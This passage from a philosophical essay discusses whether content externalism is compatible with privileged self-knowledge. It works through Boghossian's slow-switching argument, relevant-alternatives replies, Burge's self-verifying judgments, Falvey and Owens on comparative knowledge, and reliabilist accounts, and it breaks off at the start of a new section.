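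Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, describes how the twin thought became relevant. Burge had introduced switching as a mere logical possibility, which he did not think threatened self-knowledge. Boghossian then asked readers to imagine that Twin Earth actually exists and that someone has been shuttling the thinker to and from it. So these added details, rather than externalism alone, make the twin thought relevant.

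The logic is easier to see with letters. Let *E* mean that externalism is true. For a given thinker, let *R* mean that having the twin thought is a relevant alternative, and let *K* mean that she knows from the armchair what she is thinking. If the discrimination requirement and the inability premise are both correct, and hold for every possible thinker, they establish this:

- Necessarily, if *E* and *R*, then not *K*.

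Incompatibility requires more:

- Necessarily, if *E*, then not *K*.

The second claim does not follow from the first. An incompatibilist could make it follow by adding that, necessarily, if *E* then *R*. But this would mean that externalism alone makes twin thoughts relevant for every possible thinker, and Ruth appears to be a counterexample. Similarly, owning a car is compatible with knowing where it is, even though some people's cars are stolen.

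Warfield refutes one argument for incompatibility but doesn't explain how anybody knows their own thoughts. To prove compatibility, he needs at least one possible thinker of whom externalism is true and who knows what she is thinking. Ruth is the obvious candidate, but she qualifies only if she can rule out the alternatives that are relevant for her, such as a thought about gin. Boghossian's difficulty about how anyone could observe the content of a thought arises for thoughts about gin too. Gallegos's complaint about several other replies to Boghossian applies equally to Warfield's: they block the argument without explaining how people know their own thoughts, even though Boghossian's stated aim was to understand the conditions under which self-knowledge is possible.

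### If switches were common

Ludlow challenged the assumption that twin thoughts are usually irrelevant. In a 1995 paper, he argued that people undergo unnoticed switches all the time, because they move between groups that use the same word for slightly different things. For example, "pragmatism" stands for different doctrines in different philosophical circles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if such switches are common enough, twin thoughts are relevant even when no switch has occurred. Henry's case seems similar, since he is looking at a real barn, but the fake barns in the district make the possibility that he is looking at a fake one relevant.

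One of Vogel's examples shows the same pattern. A man parks his car on a side street in a large American city and remembers where he left it. If someone asks him a few hours later whether he knows where it is, he will probably say yes. Yet thieves take hundreds of cars from such streets every day, and many people would hesitate to say he knows that his hasn't been stolen. They would hesitate because other people's cars are stolen, even though his own may be safe.

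Compatibilists can question Ludlow's facts. On the usual view, content does not change as soon as someone joins a new conversation, so a brief visit to another group is not a slow switch. Warfield argued in 1997 that externalism and armchair self-knowledge would be compatible even if Ludlow had the facts right. The two might then not both be true in the actual world, but they could both be true in a possible world where people's words had more stable meanings. Ludlow replied the same year that it would be troubling enough if externalists could not actually have armchair knowledge of their thoughts.

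Warfield is right about what "incompatible" means. Ludlow's facts would show that *R* is true of many actual thinkers, but the missing step requires *R* to be true of every possible thinker.

But an incompatibilist who wants to refute externalism doesn't need that step. Suppose that people actually know what they are thinking, as nearly everyone believes, and that if externalism is true, twin thoughts are relevant for them. Given the first two premises of the discrimination argument, externalism would then imply that these people lack knowledge they have, so externalism is false. This argument would hold even if people in some other possible world had externally constituted thoughts and knew what they were thinking. A compatibilist who accepts the first two premises can save externalism from it only by disputing Ludlow's facts or admitting that many people do not know their own thoughts from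 the armchair.

### The price of the reply

Even if Ludlow is wrong about how often people change their meanings, his challenge shows that, on this reply, whether a person knows what she is thinking depends on whether switches happen around her. She cannot find this out by reflection.

Suppose a gang begins taking people from Ruth's town to Twin Earth at night. On the first day, this makes no difference to what she knows. The content of a person's thoughts takes years to change, so she could not yet easily have had a twater thought. Several years later, she could easily have been one of the people who were taken and now think about twater. The twater thought is therefore a relevant alternative, and because she can't rule it out, the present theory implies that she no longer knows what she is thinking. Yet the gang has never taken her, and she still thinks about water and correctly says so.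 If the gang disbanded and its victims came home, she would eventually regain her knowledge, again without noticing any change.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg raised this kind of worry in 2006 by appealing to an intuition that goes back to Descartes's *Second Meditation*. The intuition is that I can know what I am currently thinking even if an evil demon is deceiving me about everything outside my mind. Compatibilists who say that a switched thinker lacks this knowledge have to give up the intuition, because they defend self-knowledge only for people in favourable surroundings.

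How serious this is depends on which kind of self-knowledge one wants to save. Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, distinguishes several versions of the claim that people have special access to their own minds. On the strongest, which he calls radical Cartesianism, anyone who forms a belief about her current mental state by properly working introspection necessarily knows that she is in that state. Michaelian thinks nobody defends this version any longer. On a much weaker version, modest Cartesianism, it is a contingent fact that people's introspective beliefs about the contents of their current thoughts are justified. A single possible thinker who introspects properly but lacks knowledge of her mental state would refute radical Cartesianism, but would leave open whether actual people's introspective beliefs are justified.

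Boghossian required less of self-knowledge than Descartes did. His conditions, as Gallegos lists them, allow for error, ignorance and, in abnormal circumstances, correction by other people. Self-knowledge of this kind could well be vulnerable to one's surroundings. People already accept that Henry can lose his knowledge of barns because of fake barns he has never seen, and an externalist who compares self-knowledge with perception might expect the two to fail in similar ways.

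But Goldberg's worry does not depend on infallibility. Someone can accept that Ruth sometimes misjudges her own hopes or motives and still find it strange that she could stop knowing she is thinking about water because of a gang she has never met. Ordinary mistakes about oneself come from something in the person, such as haste, vanity or inattention. Ruth has made no mistake, and paying more attention to her thought would not help her.

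The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one attempt to preserve the intuition, based on the difference between knowing *that* one thinks something and knowing *what* one thinks. Whether someone counts as knowing what he thinks may depend on the purpose. If the purpose is to tell water thoughts from twater thoughts, Oscar does not know what he thinks. But if a sceptic challenges him to produce one truth he can be certain of, Oscar can offer "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", which must be true whichever liquid it is about. For that purpose, he may count as knowing what he thinks.

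This reply preserves less self-knowledge than Descartes wanted. Someone holding a sealed envelope may be certain that the sentence inside is true, because he trusts whoever sealed it, without knowing which sentence it is. Oscar is in a better position, because he is thinking the thought himself. But if, as this reply allows, he can be certain that his judgment is true while its content remains in question, he is not yet certain of what the Cartesian took himself to know.

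Michaelian makes a different objection, to philosophers who answer the slow-switching argument by saying that, as far as anyone knows, real people do not undergo slow switches and so may still have special access to their thoughts. He says this overlooks the possibility that we are switched ourselves, and that philosophers should not have to find out whether we are before they form a view about special access. He therefore recommends treating Oscar's case as if it were actual, and holding that if we have such access, Oscar has it too.

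His recommendation does not prove that Oscar knows what he is thinking. A philosopher can say what knowledge requires without first finding out who has it. Michaelian is nevertheless right that the relevance reply leaves its defenders in an odd position. They set out to explain how externalists can credit ordinary people with knowledge of their own minds. But if they accept the rest of the discrimination argument, they can do so only by assuming that unnoticed changes of meaning are rare, and whether they are rare is an empirical question.

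Vogel holds that the facades deprive Henry of knowledge but not of justification. Henry is in a Gettier case, in which a justified true belief falls short of knowledge because of luck. If Oscar is like Henry, he too may be justified in believing that he is thinking about water. Modest Cartesianism, a claim about justification, would then survive even if switches were common. Michaelian's own reconstruction of the slow-switching argument includes the assumption that Oscar's belief is *not* a Gettier case, and without that assumption the argument does not count against modest Cartesianism.

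However, Oscar may not be like Henry. Henry is lucky to be right, because he would have been wrong if he had been looking at a facade a little further down the road. Oscar's second-order judgment would have been true even if he had been thinking about twater. So even if the twater thought is a relevant alternative, it is hard to see how it undermines his self-knowledge. This is a good reason to be wary of the relevance reply, since a compatibilist who relies on it gives up Oscar's self-knowledge without showing that this is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some compatibilists prefer to ask why a relevant switch should undermine self-knowledge, rather than insist that switches are irrelevant.

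### Whether the twin thought is an alternative

Simon Dierig tried to defend Oscar's knowledge differently. He used a thought experiment to argue that having a twater thought is not an alternative to having a water thought. If he is right, it can't be a relevant alternative, however often someone has moved the thinker, and the relevance premise is false even for Oscar.

The definition of an alternative gives this claim some support. If an alternative to a proposition cannot be true along with it, then "Oscar is thinking that twater is wet" is an alternative to "Oscar is thinking that water is wet" only if he cannot think both things at once. But it seems that a person can. A chemist who has worked on both planets, for example, could think that water and twater are both wet, and her thought about twater would not make it false that she is thinking that water is wet.

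An incompatibilist can easily repair the argument by saying that Oscar must rule out having a twater thought *instead of* a water thought. This possibility is an alternative, because if it is true, he is not having a water thought. Dierig contended that, in repaired versions of the argument, either the usual incompatibilist support for the inability premise fails or the possibility of having the twater thought instead of the water thought is not relevant. Morvarid replied that Dierig had found no successful objection to the original argument and that his criticism of the modified one was misconceived.

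Morvarid has the stronger case, at least on the relevance premise. Boghossian's own wording already includes the correction. In the passage Gallegos quotes, the thinker has to exclude the possibility that his thought involved one concept "rather than" the other, so the chemist who thinks about both liquids at once is not a counterexample to what Boghossian wrote.

It is also hard to deny that the repaired alternative is relevant for a thinker who constantly travels between Earth and Twin Earth. The facade is relevant for Henry because there could easily have been one where he was looking, even if, without the barn, there would most probably have been a field. By the same test, a twater thought is relevant for a travelling Oscar who could easily have been on Twin Earth that day, even if he would most probably have been thinking about lunch had he not been thinking about water.

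The other half of Dierig's answer is more promising. Oscar's failure to notice when his thoughts change may not show that he cannot rule out having a twater thought instead of a water thought. But that objection is to the inability premise and would hold whether or not the twin thought was relevant. A compatibilist who wants to say that Oscar knows what he is thinking has to dispute that premise or the discrimination requirement.

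## Knowing a content without being able to compare it

If Burge is right, Oscar knows what he is thinking however often someone moves him. Burge argued for this in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), which also introduced slow switching. He began with Descartes, who thought he could not be wrong in judging that he was thinking. Burge observed that the longer judgment "I think, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration" is just as secure. According to the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), he called such judgments basic self-knowledge. He also called them self-verifying, because making the judgment makes it true.

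### Judgments that contain what they are about

Suppose Oscar is on Earth and judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." He cannot make this judgment without having the thought that water is wet, just as nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet". He is judging only that he is having that thought, so if he makes the judgment, it is true.

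As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "thinking" here means only having some mental state with a given content, and it does not imply belief. Oscar could truly judge "I am thinking that water is dry" while being sure that water is wet.

Externalism does not weaken this guarantee. Suppose Oscar's surroundings make his thought a thought about water. His judgment about what he is thinking contains that thought, so the same surroundings make it a judgment about a water thought. The same goes for his twater thoughts on Twin Earth. Oscar could be wrong only if he thought about twater while reporting a thought about water, which would require a single occurrence of a thought to have two different contents. Burge says, in a passage Kraay quotes, that the content of the judgment is "logically locked" onto the content of the thought.

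Many externalists say that the environment determines the content of both the thought and the judgment about it. Gibbons finds this less informative than it could be, because it leaves open that the environment determines each content separately. One could then ask how Oscar knows, without investigating, that the two contents match. Gibbons holds that the thought itself determines the content of the belief about it, because a conscious thought causes that belief and passes its content on to it. Burge avoids the difficulty more simply by treating the thought as part of the judgment.

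The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* presents an objection from T. Parent, who points out that a judgment that refers to itself, as one containing "with this very thought" does, is guaranteed only to be about itself, not about the first-order thought. But the phrase is unnecessary, because the guarantee comes from the judgment's having the first-order thought as a part.

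Perceptual judgments have no such guarantee. When Sam judges that the woman in front of him is Judy, the woman is separate from his judgment, so he can be unlucky and mistake Trudy for Judy. Burge calls such a mistake a brute error, meaning one that does not come from carelessness, malfunction or irrationality. Oscar cannot make a brute error about a thought that his judgment contains.

Burge can therefore accept much of what Boghossian said about coins. If Oscar had to inspect his thought to learn its content, he would be as helpless as someone trying to value a coin that looked like every other coin, but he does not inspect anything. *Content and Self-Knowledge* quotes Donald Davidson, who held a similar view, on a comparison with sunburn. A doctor who examines only the skin cannot tell whether the sun or something else burned it. Davidson thought it a basic mistake to suppose that people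 are in the same position with their own thoughts as this doctor is with the skin.

### How little the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the content of a thought, not the thinker's attitude to it. Someone can judge "I believe that writing requires concentration" without believing it, or "I fear that writing requires concentration" without any fear. Boghossian points out that the guarantee therefore does not cover our knowledge of our beliefs and desires, which we ordinarily take to be direct and authoritative. It also does not cover knowledge of passing states such as sudden wants and frights, because thinking that one is frightened does not make one frightened.

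Gibbons explains why attitudes differ from contents. Believing that the water is boiling and wanting it to be boiling have the same content, and a second-order belief about either state can take the concepts of water and boiling from it. But neither state's content includes the concept of belief or desire, so the second-order belief must get that concept elsewhere. Explaining how a person knows *what* she believes therefore doesn't explain how she knows *that* she believes it, rather than hopes or fears it. Gibbons admits that he has no explanation of the second kind of knowledge.

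The guarantee also covers only present thoughts. As the earlier discussion of Oscar's lake showed, his judgment about a thought he has just had can be false. Boghossian considers this the more damaging limit, because he takes the central cases of self-knowledge to be those in which someone has a thought and then knows what it was. The judgments in these cases do not contain the thoughts they are about, so they are not self-verifying.

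So Burge has not explained self-knowledge in general. According to the lecture notes, he seems to assume through much of the paper that he has, though he is more cautious in a footnote. But the discrimination argument covers present thoughts as well as attitudes and past thoughts. Its conclusion is that Oscar does not know what he is thinking even while he is thinking it. If Oscar's self-verifying judgments are knowledge, that conclusion is false, however few such judgments he makes.

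### Knowing a content and comparing two

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens accepted self-verifying judgments and used them, in *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism* (1994), to separate two kinds of knowledge that the argument about Oscar tends to run together. Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, quotes their definitions, which amount to this:

- Introspective knowledge of content: a person knows the contents of his occurrent thoughts and beliefs directly and authoritatively, without inferring them from observations of his environment.
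- Introspective knowledge of comparative content: for any two of his thoughts or beliefs, a person can know in the same way whether or not they have the same content.

Oscar lacks comparative knowledge of content, since he would insist that his "water" thoughts have never changed. Falvey and Owens accept this but deny that it shows anything about whether he knows the content of today's thought.

They also deny that externalism is to blame, arguing that people lack comparative knowledge of content whether or not it is true. Moya reports two of their examples, the pairs "physician" and "doctor", and "cilantro" and "coriander". A cook might buy fresh cilantro for one dish and ground coriander for another without learning that both come from the same plant. She understands each word well enough to shop and cook with it. If the two words have the same meaning, then her thoughts "cilantro grows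 in Mexico" and "coriander grows in Mexico" have the same content, but she would say that they differ. To correct herself, she would need to consult a botanist or a dictionary, because more careful reflection would not reveal the mistake.

Moya doubts the examples. He describes a man, Andrew, who thinks "physician" means "physicist" and therefore takes "Mary is a physician" and "Mary is a doctor" to express different thoughts. Moya holds that Andrew is right, because what Andrew thinks when he uses the first sentence has to do with physics. On this view, Andrew is mistaken about English but has compared his own thoughts correctly.

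This is a reasonable thing to say about Andrew, but less so about the cook, who has not confused "cilantro" with any other word. A critic could still say that her two thoughts differ in content because she could rationally accept one and doubt the other. Many philosophers individuate contents this way, and if they are right, the cook is not an example of failed comparison. Her mistake, taking one content for two, is also the reverse of Oscar's, so the examples do not directly show that people make his kind of mistake in ordinary life.

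The switching story already shows that Oscar lacks comparative knowledge. Falvey and Owens need the examples to show that this lack is not a problem peculiar to externalism. Owens had already questioned the value of such knowledge in *Psychophysical supervenience* (1992), where he attacks the Cartesian idea that a rational person can tell whether her attitudes are the same or different without relying on knowledge of the external world. He argues that this idea, often unacknowledged, is a large part of why people reject externalism.

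Oscar can know the content of each of two thoughts without being able to tell that the contents differ, unless one assumes the principle of transparency, which Boghossian adapted from a claim Michael Dummett made about the meanings of words. The principle implies that if Oscar knew both contents, he could compare them and see that they differ. But on the addition reading, he knows one fact that he would report by saying "I am thinking that water is wet", and later he knows a different fact that he would report in the same words. Neither fact is about the other thought. To conclude from them that his thoughts differ, he would have to know that he was using two concepts, which is exactly the comparative knowledge he lacks.

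### What Oscar would have believed instead

To conclude that Oscar does not know the content of his thought, an incompatibilist needs a principle that connects knowledge with relevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the one that Falvey and Owens considered, which resembles Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge must track the truth. It states when a person *fails* to know something:

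- A person does not know that *p* if his justification for believing *p* is such that, were some relevant alternative true instead, he would still believe *p*.

The principle gives the right result about Henry, who would still have believed he was looking at a barn if it had been a facade.

For Oscar on Earth, let *p* be "Oscar is thinking that water is wet" and let *q* be "Oscar is thinking that twater is wet instead". The principle can be applied to him in six steps:

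1. Grant the incompatibilist that *q* is a relevant alternative to *p*.
2. Suppose *q* had been true. Oscar would have been having a twater thought and no water thought.
3. If he had reflected, he would have made a judgment that he would express by saying "I am thinking that water is wet."
4. This judgment would have contained his twater thought, so its content would have been that he was thinking that twater is wet.
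5. That judgment would have been true, and it is not the belief that *p*.
6. So Oscar would not still have believed *p*, and the principle does not imply that he fails to know it.

Externalists hold that the same sentence can express different beliefs in different surroundings. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to infer at the third step that Oscar would have believed the same thing because he would have used the same sentence and everything would have seemed the same to him. The incompatibilist relied on the externalist claim to make *q* a possibility, and so cannot drop it when describing what Oscar would have believed about himself.

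Even on the addition reading, where Oscar has both concepts, no possible situation combines *q* with a self-verifying belief that *p*. Suppose he has a twater thought and uses his water concept to judge that he is thinking about water. If that judgment is self-verifying, it contains a water thought itself. It is therefore true, and *q*, which says that he is having a twater thought *instead*, is false.

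Moya uses almost the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. He compares the switched thinker to someone who cannot tell elms from beeches. Even if that person happens to be right every time he judges "that is an elm", he does not know that a tree is an elm, because he would have said the same of a beech. Moya claims that if the switched thinker's thought had been about twater, he would still have believed, mistakenly, that it had the content it has now.

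The comparison with the trees fails because the switched thinker's self-verifying judgment changes with his thought, while the meaning of the word "elm" doesn't change with the tree being looked at. Someone who looks at a beech and says "elm" therefore has a false belief about the beech. The switched thinker would have had a false belief only if he had also compared his thought with another, for example by judging that it had the same content as the thought he had last summer on Earth. So the principle counts against his comparative knowledge, as Falvey and Owens say, but not against his knowledge of content.

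The incompatibilist could reach his conclusion with a stricter principle that requires evidence against every relevant alternative. Oscar does not have such evidence, and Boghossian seems to have demanded it of him. But Burge would reject this principle because he holds that basic self-knowledge does not rest on evidence. Henry's case does not support it over the weaker principle either, since the weaker one already explains why Henry does not know.

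If the weaker principle is right, this reply allows for more self-knowledge than the claim that twin thoughts are usually irrelevant. It implies that Oscar knows what he is thinking on each planet, and that Ruth keeps her knowledge when the gang starts work in her town, because her self-verifying judgments remain just as secure however relevant the twater thought becomes. A traveller who learns of the switches presents a further difficulty, because he may come to doubt judgments that are true.

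### Truth that nobody could miss

Showing that Oscar passes a test for ignorance does not show that he knows. Brueckner objected that even an infallible judgment may fall short of knowledge. For example, a man who guesses that 1,009 is prime cannot be wrong, because 1,009 is necessarily prime, but he still does not know that it is.

The threat to self-knowledge is clearer when someone barely understands the words he is using. McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, takes an example from *In Cold Blood*, Truman Capote's book about two criminals, Dick Hickock and Perry Smith. As they discuss whether anyone might see them commit a robbery, Perry says, "The ineffable happens, things do take a turn." He seems to think "ineffable" means something like "unexpected". Dick says he is always using "hundred-dollar words he doesn't half know the meaning of".

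Suppose Perry repeats his sentence to himself and judges, "I am thinking that the ineffable happens." If he has the thought at all, his judgment is self-verifying. As McCullagh reads Burge, Perry could fail to know his thought only if he couldn't ascribe it to himself, and he can do that as well as anyone. Yet most people would say that he doesn't really know what he is saying. McCullagh concludes that self-knowledge as Burge conceives it is "entirely too easy". People would have no use for the idea of knowing one's own thoughts if practically nobody could fail to know them.

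McCullagh partly accepts Burge's idea. He proposes that there are several kinds of self-knowledge, and that a person may have one without another. Perry has made a statement about the ineffable, and he has whatever knowledge of that statement comes with being able to make it. But the belief he meant it to express was about the unexpected, so he lacks the kind of self-knowledge people have when their words match the beliefs they mean to express.

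Oscar has no such problem. On either planet, he uses "water" as his neighbours do, and when he says that water is wet, he expresses the belief he means to express. Some critics have still suggested that a switched thinker does not understand his thoughts well enough to know them (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1994 paper by Quassim Cassam). But if understanding thoughts about water means being able to tell water from XYZ, nobody understood them in 1750, and many people who have never been switched do not understand them now. Oscar knows as much about the liquid he is thinking of as Ruth does.

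Perry is a greater problem for externalism about social surroundings. Burge's patient believes that arthritis can spread to the thigh, so he only partly understands the concept, and Burge's argument depends on the patient still being able to think with it. The patient's judgment "I am thinking that I have arthritis in my thigh" is self-verifying. It seems less clear whether he knows what he is thinking, because he has a poor grasp of the concept rather than because he cannot compare it with a twin.

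### Entitlement and critical reasoning

A self-verifying judgment must have something that the guess about 1,009 lacks. Boghossian allowed that a person can know a contingent fact without evidence. His example was "I am here now", which is justified whenever anyone thinks it, because of the concepts involved. But he doubted that self-knowledge was like this, because he thought knowledge based on no evidence should not be subject to error, ignorance or differences in skill. People's knowledge of their own minds is subject to all three.

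The lecture notes raise a good question about how this is supposed to follow and where a priori knowledge would fit in. Mathematicians do not rely on observation, yet they make mistakes, overlook theorems and differ greatly in ability. So knowledge can be independent of empirical evidence and still be fallible and incomplete.

Burge answered in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996) that people have an entitlement to their judgments about their own thoughts. Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, quotes Burge's definition of an entitlement as the status of "operating in an appropriate way in accord with the norms of reason". A person can have this status without being able to say what the norms are. For example, a child is entitled to believe what she sees, even though she could not defend the reliability of eyesight.

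What entitles people to judgments about their own minds, Burge argued, is the part these judgments play in critical reasoning, by which he meant reasoning in which someone considers her reasons *as* reasons and assesses them. Suppose a woman believes that the library is shut. She asks herself why, finds that she was relying on its being Sunday, remembers that it now opens on Sundays, and gives up the belief. To do this, she has to make judgments about what she thinks and why. Burge's argument runs roughly as follows:

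1. Critical reasoning involves judgments about one's own thoughts and reasons.
2. If a person were not entitled to those judgments, reviewing her reasons could not make her thinking any more reasonable.
3. Reviewing one's reasons does make one's thinking more reasonable, because it gives one some rational control over it.
4. So people are entitled to those judgments.

Burge added that judgments in this role must be immune to brute error. When the woman finds that her reason for thinking the library shut is bad, she immediately has a reason to change her mind. Burge thought that if she knew of her reason only by a sort of inner observation, she would always need further assurance that she had observed it correctly, so the connection would not be immediate.

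None of this mentions the thinker's surroundings. *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998) therefore describes the entitlement as environmentally neutral, in that it does not depend on whether anything outside the body helps to fix what the person is thinking. That would explain why Burge thinks Oscar keeps his entitlement throughout his travels. On either planet, Oscar can review his reasons for believing that water is wet.

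The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a doubt raised by Christopher Peacocke, similar to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*. He asks whether people are entitled to judgments about their thoughts because critical reasoning uses them, or whether critical reasoning can use them only because people are already entitled to them. The second seems more plausible, just as a courier's job requires a valid passport but does not make her passport valid.

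Larkin makes the related point that the four steps show at most that people have *some* warrant for these judgments. The warrant might still come from a reliable process, which is the reliabilist view Burge wanted to avoid. Larkin thinks Burge therefore needs a stronger principle: if someone must have a certain belief in order to reason critically, this by itself warrants the belief.

Larkin then argues that the stronger principle has an absurd consequence. Suppose a woman judges that she believes there is a table in front of her, and uses this judgment in reviewing her reasons. If the judgment has to be immune to brute error, and she is thinking properly, then it must be true, so she must believe that there is a table. Her critical reasoning therefore requires her belief about the table as well as her judgment about that belief. By the stronger principle, she has a warrant for believing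 there is a table that does not depend on seeing it.

Burge could reply that the principle covers only the judgments a person uses to review her reasons, not the beliefs under review. That would fit his purpose, because critical reasoning often begins with a belief that turns out to be unwarranted, as the woman's belief about the library was. But he would then be admitting that being necessary for critical reasoning isn't always enough to warrant a belief. He would still need to explain, as Peacocke asked, what it is about the reviewing judgments that gives them a warrant when the beliefs they review do not get one.

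Peacocke offered his own explanation, which he called conceptual redeployment. When a person ascribes a thought to herself, she reuses the concepts she used in the thought. Burge also drew on this idea in a later paper. Redeployment distinguishes Oscar from the man who guesses about 1,009. Oscar's judgment is true because he forms it by reusing the concept he is already using, whereas the guesser's belief is true because of a fact about numbers, and nothing in how he forms the belief is sensitive to that fact.

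Critical reasoning is also a problem for the claim that Oscar can do without comparative knowledge. To check whether an argument is valid, a person has to check that its terms keep the same meaning throughout. As Ludlow's objection to the addition reading showed, an Oscar with both concepts can switch from one to the other in the middle of an argument, and he could not find the mistake however often he reviewed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the worry that self-verifying judgments give Oscar only a "hollow" self-knowledge, because they do not protect him from simple logical errors that we would expect a rational person to avoid.

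This is a bigger problem for Burge than for Falvey and Owens. If people are entitled to self-knowledge because critical reasoning requires it, and critical reasoning also requires them to compare contents, then the same argument ought to entitle them to their comparisons. But Oscar's comparisons are often false through no fault of his own, and Burge said that judgments in this role are not open to such brute error. Burge would have to say that people can reason critically despite occasional mistakes of this kind, just as they can when they fail to notice that a word is ambiguous. Falvey and Owens never claimed that knowledge of content would keep anyone's reasoning valid. According to McCullagh, they see no problem in the lack of comparative knowledge, whereas Boghossian thinks it challenges how we explain people's behaviour by their thoughts, and Keith Butler considers it a serious problem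 for externalism.

### Getting it right without trying

Even someone who accepts that Oscar's judgment is warranted may feel that he has done too little to earn it. Moya reports that some philosophers find self-knowledge of Burge's kind "a rather anaemic cognitive achievement". Moya thinks the account is ultimately correct, but says that giving up comparative knowledge would be "too cheap a victory" over the incompatibilist. Bartholain expresses a similar unease by contrasting Oscar with the expert on crows.

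Any thinker who makes a self-verifying judgment passes the test Falvey and Owens apply, whatever his surroundings and however dull he is. Similarly, if a teacher marked each pupil's paper against an answer key copied from that paper, all the pupils would get full marks, whether or not they had learned the subject. So passing the test is poor evidence that Oscar knows what he is thinking. But Falvey and Owens did not need it to be, because they were answering the incompatibilist's claim that Oscar fails a condition on knowledge, and he does not fail this one.

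Lack of effort does not count against knowledge in other cases either. Nobody has to try hard to be right in judging that he exists. Care helps prevent error when a belief might not match the fact it concerns, as when someone judges distances or reads a faded label. It isn't needed for a self-verifying judgment, which is made true by containing the thought it is about. Burge held that a person can know what he is thinking without knowing a lot *about* the thought.

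Boghossian offers evidence that self-knowledge takes effort. People can decide how much attention to pay to their thoughts, some adults report their inner states better than others, and most adults do it better than children. These differences would be puzzling if knowing one's thoughts were as easy as thinking them, but the limits of Burge's account help explain them. A distracted person may form no judgment about her thought, or may form one only after the thought has gone. She may also mistake a hope for an expectation, since the guarantee does not cover attitudes. These failures of attention, memory and classification are compatible with her being unable to mistake the content of a thought while she is ascribing it to herself.

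A harder version of the complaint concerns Ruth, who knows that she is thinking about water and not about gin. On Burge's account, she is right because her judgment contains her thought, and if she had been thinking about gin, her judgment would have been about gin. The same explanation covers why Oscar is right about water and twater. But Ruth would notice if her thoughts turned from water to gin, and she could clap for one and jump for the other. Oscar can do neither with water and twater, and this ability is arguably part of knowing what one is thinking. Kraay defends Burge's theory against the memory argument but still concludes that it has little explanatory value.

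Falvey and Owens can describe this as a difference in comparative knowledge, which Ruth has about water and gin but Oscar lacks about water and twater. That is accurate, but it leaves open how much comparison the ordinary idea of self-knowledge includes. A man who could never tell whether any two of his thoughts had the same content would still be right each time he judged "I am thinking that so-and-so", but a moment later he would have no idea whether he was still thinking the same thing. Few people would say that he knew his own mind. Knowing what one thinks may therefore require some ability to compare thoughts, even if no single self-verifying judgment depends on it.

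Oscar is very different from that man. He can tell his thoughts about water from his thoughts about gin, milk, rain and nearly everything else, and fails only with thoughts about twater. An incompatibilist will reply that this failure matters because Oscar's travels have made thoughts about twater a relevant alternative. But the incompatibilist then has to explain why a person must be able to compare his thought with a relevant alternative when his judgment would have been true whichever of the two he was having. Henry's case doesn't explain this, because his judgment would have been false if he had been looking at a fake barn.

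## Reliabilist accounts of knowing one's own thoughts

Burge's guarantee covers only judgments that contain the thoughts they are about, and he had trouble explaining why even those amount to knowledge. Reliabilists have a simpler explanation. They hold that whether a belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, depends on how reliably the person formed it, even if he can't show that it was reliable. Oscar has no evidence that he is thinking about water rather than twater, but if his judgments about his thoughts are reliable, a reliabilist can say that he doesn't need any.

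### One belief or a whole range

Reliabilists disagree about how much a person has to be reliable about. Michaelian distinguishes two views:

- Process reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1979, says that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable, roughly, if it tends to produce more true beliefs than false ones.
- Counterfactual reliabilism, which comes from Nozick's work of 1981, says that a person knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, he believes it, and he tracks its truth. To track it, he must be such that he would believe *p* if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

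On the process view, a belief's justification depends on the whole range of beliefs that the same process produces, while the counterfactual view concerns only *p*. A birdwatcher who misnames most birds but would never miss a robin or mistake another bird for one can know, on the counterfactual view, that the bird on the fence is a robin. On the process view, his belief is unjustified if it came from his general way of naming birds. Henry's case is the reverse. He does not track the truth, but his belief may still be justified because good eyesight in daylight usually produces true beliefs.

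The difference matters for introspection. If people are bad at introspecting most things but good at introspecting the contents of their current thoughts, they can easily count as knowing those contents on the counterfactual view, but may not on the process view. If introspection is usually right but sometimes wrong, all the beliefs it produces can count as justified on the process view, including some that do not track the truth.

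### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a district contains nine barn facades and one real barn. Henry looks at each of the ten structures once and judges every time, "That is a barn," so he is right one time in ten.

Suppose Oscar spends a long time on Earth and a long time on Twin Earth, and on each planet he judges 1,000 times, "I am thinking that water is wet." Suppose also that each switch replaces the concept he expresses with "water," and that he makes these judgments only after the change is complete. His judgments on Earth report water thoughts and his judgments on Twin Earth report twater thoughts, so all 2,000 are true.

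Suppose someone now draws two of the 2,000 thoughts at random and asks Oscar whether they have the same content. He always says yes. Of the remaining 1,999 thoughts, 999 have the same content as the first one drawn, so he is right just under half the time.

His score on comparisons depends heavily on how he has divided his time. If he had 1,900 of the thoughts on Earth and 100 on Twin Earth, he would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and Ruth, who has never left Earth, would be right every time. They would score higher than the first Oscar because they had encountered fewer differences in content, not because they were better at noticing them. By contrast, his judgments about present thoughts are all true however he divides his time.

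If the switch adds a second concept instead of replacing the first, the 2,000 judgments are still true, provided each contains the thought it reports. But Oscar's thoughts on Twin Earth are no longer all twater thoughts. Suppose 200 of his 1,000 thoughts there are memories of Earth and involve his old concept. Two thoughts drawn at random from the whole period then involve the same concept about 52 per cent of the time. For two thoughts drawn from the stay on Twin Earth alone, the figure is about 68 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the new concept had replaced the old one.

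Addition also allows mistakes like the one Oscar made about the lake. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 judgments come a moment too late to contain the thoughts they report, and that Oscar uses the wrong one of his two concepts in half of these. Then 1,950 of his judgments, or 97.5 per cent, are true. Burge's guarantee does not cover the 100 late judgments, but a process reliabilist can treat them like the rest, as products of a process that is nearly always right.

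### Thoughts that cause beliefs about themselves

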